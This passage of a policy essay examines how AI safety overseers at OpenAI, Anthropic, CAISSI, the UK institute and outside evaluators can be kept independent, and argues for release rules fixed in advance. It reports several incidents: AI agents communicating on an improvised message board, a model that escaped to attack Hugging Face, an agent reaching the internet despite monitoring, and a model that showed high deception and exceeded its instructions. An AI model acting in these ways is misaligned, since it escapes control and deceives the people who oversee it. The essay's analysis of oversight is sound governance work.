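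However, candour and safety are hard to separate completely. Murati testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that this was not true (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*). This is one executive's account. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, so the verdict does not tell us whether Murati's account is accurate. If it is accurate, the directors had lost the fourth control, because a board can't oversee safety reviews if it can't trust what the chief executive says about them.

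### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California dropped their objections only after it accepted conditions. The business is now a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

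The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. Altman left the committee in September 2024.

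These protections are better than those the 2023 board had, because the company promised them to two state attorneys general. They are also narrower, since the listed power covers releases, and OpenAI's September 2026 decision was about training.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners who opposed the restructuring, quoted this testimony and called it encouraging. The testimony doesn't include how long the delays lasted or what the company lost by them. If the committee only delayed a model by a week when the launch date was flexible, it did not face the kind of pressure the directors faced in 2023.

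Not For Private Gain raised greater concerns about the committee's resources. Its members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel whose work, according to Kolter, ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health. The committee's budget comes from the company it reviews, which has to supply the nonprofit with the people and money it reasonably needs. The agreement that sets out this support is secret.

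It is also unclear how much the committee is told. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about these earlier failures. The committee has a right to receive whatever the company's directors receive, but that doesn't help if executives don't inform the directors either.

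The nonprofit's directors, who choose one another, could remove Kolter. In September 2026 all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined that July, and both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The agreement gave the nonprofit until late October to have a second director who was not also on the company's board. Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee was announced on 9 September, would meet this condition as long as he stays off the company's board.

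When Christiano joined the board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A director who says this publicly is harder to remove quietly. But Christiano has one vote, and most of the directors owe duties to both the nonprofit and the company.

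### The dismissal of three safety employees

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang had helped lead the programme on safety cases, the structured safety documentation that OpenAI was urging the whole industry to adopt.

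OpenAI and the three dismissed researchers disagree about the reasons. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its reply that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job".

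Korbak, Balesni and Wang sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, all internal bodies. They denied leaking a story about a new OpenAI technique that made models harder to monitor. They said the company was still writing its rules on contact with investigators during the investigation, and that Korbak had followed the rules as they stood. They also said that Balesni had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed and had reported accidentally opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so.

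The letter objected mainly to the effect on the staff who remained. It argued that if conduct that was normal in September could cost someone their job in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. It asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, to make sure its models can still be monitored, and to keep its promises to outside auditors.

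Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, especially details of how its models escape, and privacy law and common decency limit what it can say about former employees. But OpenAI has not shown anyone outside the company that these three leaked any. The letter is a defence by people whose reputations are at stake, although it describes specific events that OpenAI could check.

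In their letter, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR among its first embedded assessors. That is some evidence against the theory that the company wanted to stop working with METR, but it doesn't remove the dismissals' effect on employees deciding how frankly to answer an assessor's questions.

Protecting safety staff from removal would have helped both sides here. OpenAI could have suspended the employees from sensitive work, put its reasons in writing, and let Kolter's committee examine the evidence before the dismissals took effect. If the committee had agreed that the employees broke a clear rule, the company's account would have been far more convincing. If it had disagreed, OpenAI would have kept three safety employees, two of whom knew a lot about the Hugging Face attack.

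### Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also became a public benefit corporation, but it divides control differently. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, has much of the control. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. The trustees choose their own successors.

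When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The founders can therefore fill the other three seats even if every public shareholder votes against them.

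| Question | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model safe enough to release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| Can Anthropic rely on the argument that rivals pose much of the risk anyway? | The same two people, if the board and the trust both approve | Either the board or the trust, by refusing |
| Who fills four of the seven board seats? | The trust, with extra approval for one seat | Shareholders, only by changing the trust |
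| Who fills the other three? | The founders | Nobody, but four directors can outvote three |
| Should the trust keep its powers? | Founders and employees together | Nobody |

The first two rows follow *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary on who could make an AI company miss its revenue target. The last row follows *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's prospectus.

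In ordinary circumstances, the trust has control. Its four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But Anthropic's rules also allow something close to what happened next at OpenAI. If the founders and employees acted together, they could overrule the trust without first threatening to move to another company.

People who think OpenAI's directors blundered will see this as a sensible fail-safe, but it is less reassuring to anyone who worries that a chief executive and loyal staff might want to release a dangerous model. The arrangement would work the same way if the founders and staff wanted a delay and the trust's directors preferred to launch.

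One of the trust's four board seats needs extra approval, and a refusal could leave the trust's directors one short of a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the four seats was vacant in early October. That left the board with three directors from the trust and three others, and Amodei would have broken a tie under the rules in force before the listing.

Enforcing the trust's terms is difficult for outsiders. Sharma points out that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. The company was approaching a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so few investors could afford the stake. But the same rule also keeps out investors who might sue to force a launch.

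The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the directors it appoints may be independent of the founders but still depend on them to explain what a test result means.

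Shareholders can put pressure on the board through financing as well as votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google and the chipmaker Broadcom both bought shares in the listing. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to pay for it, and Google can provide up to another $10 billion in financing under certain conditions. Neither company can outvote the founders, but either could become less willing to finance Anthropic after a long delay.

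Anthropic has a cushion in the roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from the share sales. That covers about 15% of its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Sharma suggests that before each launch, the finance chief should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. It is too late for a board to learn during a review that a delay would cause a financial crisis.

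Public benefit status adds only a little protection. Scholars told the Associated Press that it lets directors put the public ahead of profit but leaves them wide discretion over how to measure the benefit (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

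After most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups, each serving three-year terms. Under Delaware law, shareholders can dismiss directors on a board of this kind only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Future directors may therefore be protected from dismissal without cause, a protection that American officials have been losing.

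### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, and dismissed him within days. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

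The next director resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute then took over as acting director while keeping an existing job. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By 8 November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials told the Associated Press this anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, ABC News reported. They evidently don't believe current staff have much protection.

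The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which equals the centre's annual budget roughly every 80 minutes.

There is a good argument for moving the centre closer to the president. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move, since the White House makes the main decisions about AI. Supporters told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An independent tester is useless if nobody reads its reports, and $10 million does not pay for many experts who could work at a developer instead.

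Critics fear that the White House could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the industry. The news reports describe no case of this happening. The pressure might also work against the industry, as the government stopped Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreigners. The critics are worried because a president who publicly opposes a slowdown now has influence over all four controls, except for the share of the budget that Congress decides and the access that developers grant.

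CAISSI can have the benefits of being close to the White House without giving it control over findings. CAISSI's leaders could brief it every week under a rule that barred anyone at the White House from seeing a test report before the staff had signed it. If the budget rises and unwelcome findings stay in the reports, the supporters of closeness will have been right. But CAISSI has had three leaders in one year, counting the acting one, and similar turnover predicted trouble at central banks.

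### The dispute over British testing

Leading developers had let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, test their models before release. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies".

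Anthropic appears to have complied. It released its Mythos 5.1 model only to certain American organisations and not to the British institute, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

The official reason is reasonable, since a model that is good at finding security flaws could expose weaknesses in American government systems that are better fixed before more people can use it. Giving an ally's testers access adds some risk of a leak, even if it is small.

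Withholding the model from the British institute would remove a second opinion from people whom no American official can dismiss. Cairncross runs the office that made the request and also helps to manage CAISSI. If American testers missed a danger, or someone persuaded them to soften a finding, the British institute would have been the public body most likely to notice before release. A short delay would preserve that check if the British testers still got the model before launch. After launch, they could report a danger but not prevent the release.

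British testing was always voluntary, so the institute had no right to insist on it. The institute had more money and experience than its American counterpart, but it lost access to a major model because of a request made to someone else. A large budget and secure jobs cannot make up for losing access.

### Outside evaluators

No government can dismiss the staff of groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but a developer decides whether to invite these groups, what they may examine and whether to invite them again. It can also replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one without dismissing anyone.

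METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. Other evaluators sell their services. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, is a company whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That investment is small and OpenAI presumably knows about it, but it could make some people doubt a harsh report on an OpenAI model.

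Donors' views can also put pressure on an evaluator. Much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from people who are very worried about catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding models safe might fear losing its next grant. An evaluator paid by a developer worries about losing that income if it finds models dangerous. Taking money from both sources would be safer than depending on one, as long as the evaluator could afford to lose either.

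Access is a bigger problem than payment. Korbak and colleagues report that in September 2026 Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. This is generous, but OpenAI can also remove employees, as it did when it had Korbak escorted from the building. METR lost its main technical contact when he left. An evaluator that has spent months learning a company's systems has a lot to lose by offending it.

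Evaluators do have some power over developers. OpenAI wanted METR's name on the Hugging Face investigation because people trust METR, and they would trust it less if it wrote only what developers liked. An evaluator could also embarrass a developer by saying publicly that the developer had cut off its access. This threat works best for the few evaluators with strong reputations, especially soon after an incident, when the company most needs outside reassurance.

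A fixed contract would reduce the developer's power over the evaluator. It could guarantee access for a year, name the systems the evaluator may inspect, and require written reasons and several months' notice to end the contract. The developer could still cut off an evaluator who leaked secrets, but could not end access because of an unwelcome finding.

### Scoring the bodies on the four controls

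In the scores below, a body gets 0 if someone who may want a particular decision has sole control, 1 if that person shares control or faces real limits on it, and 2 if they have little or no control. The Federal Reserve is included for comparison. The scores are judgements about the arrangements at the end of 2026, and someone else might reasonably score several of them a point higher or lower.

| Body | Appointment | Removal | Budget | Information |
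|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's trust-chosen directors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAISSI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| METR, when it evaluates OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Federal Reserve governors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a zero in one row can undo the protection provided by the others. For example, METR's independent funding is of little use if OpenAI stops inviting it to evaluate its models.

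The Federal Reserve's biggest advantage over the AI bodies is that it can require banks to hand over information, while the three testers in the table have to ask developers for it. Among public bodies that oversee AI, the European Commission comes closest to the Federal Reserve, because the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. A similar power would help CAISSI or the British institute more than a longer term for its director would.

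The lack of full-time staff for OpenAI's committee would be the cheapest problem to fix, since a handful of analysts would cost a trivial share of the company's budget. They would need to report to Kolter, and only the committee should be able to dismiss them.

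## Decision rules set before the pressure begins

An overseer with a secure job and a full staff can still relax the standard for a model that customers and investors are waiting for. A decision rule set before anyone knows which model is at stake makes this harder. The rule specifies what evidence a release requires, what happens if that evidence is missing, and whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the overseer must show that it is dangerous.

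The timing matters because people tend to adjust their standards to suit the outcome they want. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked volunteers to assess applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. Volunteers tended to rate a quality as more important for the job when a man had it than when a woman did. The bias disappeared when volunteers committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

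Clinical trials are a larger example. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined big US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Standard treatment had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

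### What a lower bar costs

Suppose a safety test gives every model a score, and the scores of unsafe models follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Release requires a score above 2. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the share of unsafe models that pass is:

1 − Φ(2) = 2.3%

If pressure lowers the bar from 2 to 1.5, the share of unsafe models that pass the test rises from 2.3% to 1 − Φ(1.5) = 6.7%, so nearly three times as many unsafe models are released.

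A lower bar also has benefits. Suppose safe models score 3 on average, with the same spread. The next table shows both kinds of error, including when a developer can retake the test or one test in ten produces no valid result.

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Bar lowered to 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Bar raised to 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
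| Score above 2 on any of five attempts | 10.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Score above 2, but release if there is no result | 12.0% | 14.3% |
| Score above 2, but hold back if there is no result | 2.0% | 24.3% |

Out of 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, lowering the bar from 2 to 1.5 would release about eight more safe models and 0.44 more unsafe ones. The lower bar is therefore better only if releasing an unsafe model does less than about 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. People can reasonably disagree about how the two harms compare, and they should have that argument before a launch date gives anyone a reason to prefer one answer.

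In this example, unlimited retests and a careless default do more damage than lowering the bar, though both leave the bar at 2 and would look harmless in a press release. A rule that sets only a pass mark therefore misses both of these larger risks. The figures are invented, since nobody has a large sample of models known to be unsafe. Five tests of the same model would also not be fully independent, so retests would help an unsafe model less than the table suggests.

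### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked badly past them. The engineers wanted to wait until the seals were at least that warm.

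NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. The data were mixed, since joints had also leaked during a launch at 75°F. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four Thiokol managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

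Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but the night before the launch, the engineers had to show beyond doubt that it was not. They couldn't, because they had never tested a launch that cold. Under the usual burden, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

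The engineers could have made a better case with the data they had, but they mostly showed NASA the flights on which seals were damaged, which hid the link between cold and damage. The commission looked at all the earlier flights and found damage on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated from data available before the launch that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

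The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers knowingly took a reckless gamble that night. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal over the years, because shuttles kept returning safely with them. An AI panel could make the same mistake by accepting a slightly worse result each time because the last model caused no disaster. The panel could see this drift by comparing each model with the original limit instead of with the previous model.

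Mulloy's objection is a problem for anyone who favours fixed rules, because he was defending one. Someone can use a rule to dismiss a danger the rule doesn't mention, so AI release rules need a default for dangers that nobody listed. For example, if a qualified tester reports a specific new danger with evidence, the release could wait until the developer has answered the report.

### Deadlines at the FDA

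Review deadlines, which are also set in advance, can make decisions worse. Under the 1992 law that introduced fees for drug companies, the FDA aimed to review urgent drugs within six months and others within twelve, later cut to ten. In a 2008 study of these deadlines, Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. They compared drugs approved in those months with drugs approved at other times.

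Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8. After FDA staff disputed the data, a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked last-minute approvals to more safety problems, and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline anyway.

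The FDA could meet the deadline by approving a drug, rejecting it or asking for more data. But the deadline fixed only the date and left the amount of evidence to judgement, so when time ran short, it was easier to compromise on the evidence. A deadline for an AI panel would be safer if the rule also fixed the answer for an unfinished review. For example, the panel would have to reply by day 14, and if a required test was missing, it would have to answer "not yet" and name the test. The developer would still get a prompt answer and know how to change it.

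### The COVID vaccine and Aduhelm

In 2020 the FDA kept to a standard for COVID vaccines despite pressure from the president. It wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, and a shorter follow-up could also have failed to show that protection faded quickly. The standard made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely.

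President Trump said in September that the stricter two-month standard sounded political and that the White House might not approve it. White House officials delayed the guidance. On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the standard a "political hit job" on Twitter.

Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied on 20 November when it had the two months of follow-up data the FDA required, and received authorisation on 11 December. The wait did harm, because more than a thousand Americans were dying of COVID every day. But the FDA had set the two-month standard before anyone knew which vaccines worked, so nobody could say it had chosen that standard to help or hurt Pfizer.

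It is hard to know how much the written standard helped. Nine drug companies had publicly promised in September not to seek approval before their trials showed that a vaccine was safe and effective, so the firms that would have gained from a weaker standard were not asking for one. An AI overseer may face companies that do ask. The standard was also a simple number, so journalists and doctors could easily notice any attempt to weaken it.

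The FDA moved to an easier standard for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after seeing the evidence. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

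The Alzheimer's Association, a patients' charity that received some money from Biogen, campaigned for approval. Patients and families told the FDA that they could not wait for another trial. Their testimony was legitimate input on how much risk patients would accept, but it could not show whether the drug worked.

The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 through a different route, accelerated approval. The agency relied on the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, which it judged reasonably likely to predict a benefit. FDA officials had told the advisers the previous November that they were not using plaque in this way. Three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation found in 2022 that the agency had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval, then switched to accelerated approval after a three-week review. The investigation also found at least 115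 contacts between the FDA and Biogen in one year.

None of this proves that the campaign caused the approval. Accelerated approval was an established legal route, and some FDA scientists believed in the drug. It was also plausible that clearing plaque would help patients, since a later drug that does so, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. But Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for Aduhelm outside trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

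The FDA kept its ordinary standard but used a different one. An AI developer could do the same if its rules offered several routes to release. For instance, if a model failed its cyberattack test, the company could decide to rely on how well its filters blocked misuse. That may be a good way to judge a model, but the developer should have to choose it before seeing the test results.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

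On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Ray described the model as shelved.

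Cancelling a launch a few weeks ahead is expensive and embarrassing, so the decision is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that a rule did so, because the Associated Press reported no score or pass mark. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Deception falls under a research category that has no release threshold of its own. The closest thing to a limit on deception is a suggested argument that a model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of it.

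Outsiders can't tell whether a company has changed a release standard it never published. The announcement came during OpenAI's September training pause, one day before both its developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives. The model may have been bad enough to fail in any month, or OpenAI may have become stricter because a release that week would have looked reckless. If OpenAI had published a maximum rate of deception in August, outsiders could have checked whether it applied the same standard in September.

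OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks more clearly require proof that a model is safe. OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so, even without direct evidence. It did this with an earlier Astra model on 7 August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI then began monitoring all use of the model with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. A rule requiring proof of danger, like the one Thiokol's engineers faced, would have left the model under weaker controls for those 25 days.

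A default also has to work when people are busy or reluctant. 日本時事新聞 reported that when an agent got onto the internet in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. It is unclear whether the alarm was serious enough to trigger OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run if they can't rule out an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, so it no longer depends on a person who could be persuaded to let the run continue. Research models also stop producing output if the system that controls them fails.

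### Safety cases and staged reviews

A developer that has to produce a safety case carries the burden of proof in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised arguments, built to withstand challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough.

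A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A developer might claim that its model will not help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, because the model refuses most such requests, a filter catches most of the rest, and staff ban persistent offenders before they succeed. If nobody has tested the filter against skilled attackers, a reviewer can point to that gap, which would be much easier to miss in a single overall judgement that the model is safe.

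A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was "safe anyway". A developer that has already announced a launch could easily write its safety case on the assumption that its system is safe. The developer should therefore agree with an outside reviewer, before testing begins, on the list of claims and the evidence each one needs.

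On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now they are a goal that overseers can't enforce. OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not plan for.

OpenAI's staged reviews are closer to a working rule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards both go through a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves.

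Reviewers can more easily be honest in early reviews because less money depends on the result. Telling employees that they can't use a model yet costs far less than cancelling a public launch. But each approval makes the next refusal harder, because by the last review hundreds of employees may rely on the model and the marketing team may have set a launch date. OpenAI could limit this by setting the pass marks for all three stages before the first review, and by not counting an earlier approval as evidence of safety.

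### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included one of the first rules for stopping AI development. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Other developers adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that these set conditions for halting development, but that developers might update them over time.

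Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company preferred more flexible responses over binding itself in advance.

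There is a serious safety argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the next dangerous model may come from someone less careful. People applying a very burdensome rule are also tempted to find that every model falls just below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old rule with a public roadmap for safety work, commitments that take competitors into account, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. Anthropic (2026) presented these as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

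Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some had concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Mowshowitz thought a newspaper's description of Anthropic as yielding to competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong.

The critics have a strong point about timing. A company that can drop its commitments when competition gets fierce has not committed to much. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not stop, and could have written an exception for that case. OpenAI's framework has an exception that lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the release, expects no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI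 judges most of these conditions itself, but it did write them down beforehand.

To its credit, Anthropic changed a general policy openly instead of pretending that a particular model was safe. But it announced the new version on the day it took effect, so nobody outside the company could object before the old commitment was gone.

### When rules go stale

There is a good case for flexible judgement in AI, because models change faster than rules do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023. A test that was difficult in 2023 may now be trivial, and a model may develop a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. A fixed rule could also hold back a safe model for failing an obsolete test, without making anyone safer.

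But waiting to write the rules is also risky. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before reaching that level. When Astra seemed to have reached it in August 2026, the company was still rewriting the framework, so it had to decide what a Critical model required while researchers waited to continue their work.

Tests go out of date much faster than the rest of a rule. Requirements such as "the developer must show that the model is safe", "no result means no release" and "one retest at most" would have made as much sense in 2023 as in 2026. A rule could keep these requirements fixed for years and let an outside evaluator replace the tests every few months. For each model, the evaluator would name the tests and pass marks before the developer had any results.

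New tests should not apply to a model already under review, whichever way they would change the result. Otherwise a developer could replace a test that its model failed, and campaigners could demand another test each time a model passed. If a new danger appears, the panel could order a 14-day hold, which would then end unless the evaluator had found evidence of the danger.

### Making rules harder to change

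Someone eventually has to change even the fixed parts of the rules, and OpenAI makes this fairly easy. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them, just as it decides on releases. A chief executive who wants to release a model that breaks a rule can therefore change the rule first, unless the board steps in.

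Changes to a safety rule could take effect 90 days after publication and apply only to models whose testing starts after that. A developer with a failing model would then gain nothing from weakening the rule, because that model would still be tested under the old one. With this waiting period, Anthropic's February change would have taken effect on 25 May, giving critics three months to argue against it.

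But ninety days is a long time in AI. Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy between 2 April and 26 May, and some of those revisions may well have been improvements that should not have waited. The delay could apply only to changes in the limits, defaults and burden of proof. A faulty test could be corrected at once, provided the outside evaluator, not the developer, confirmed the fault.

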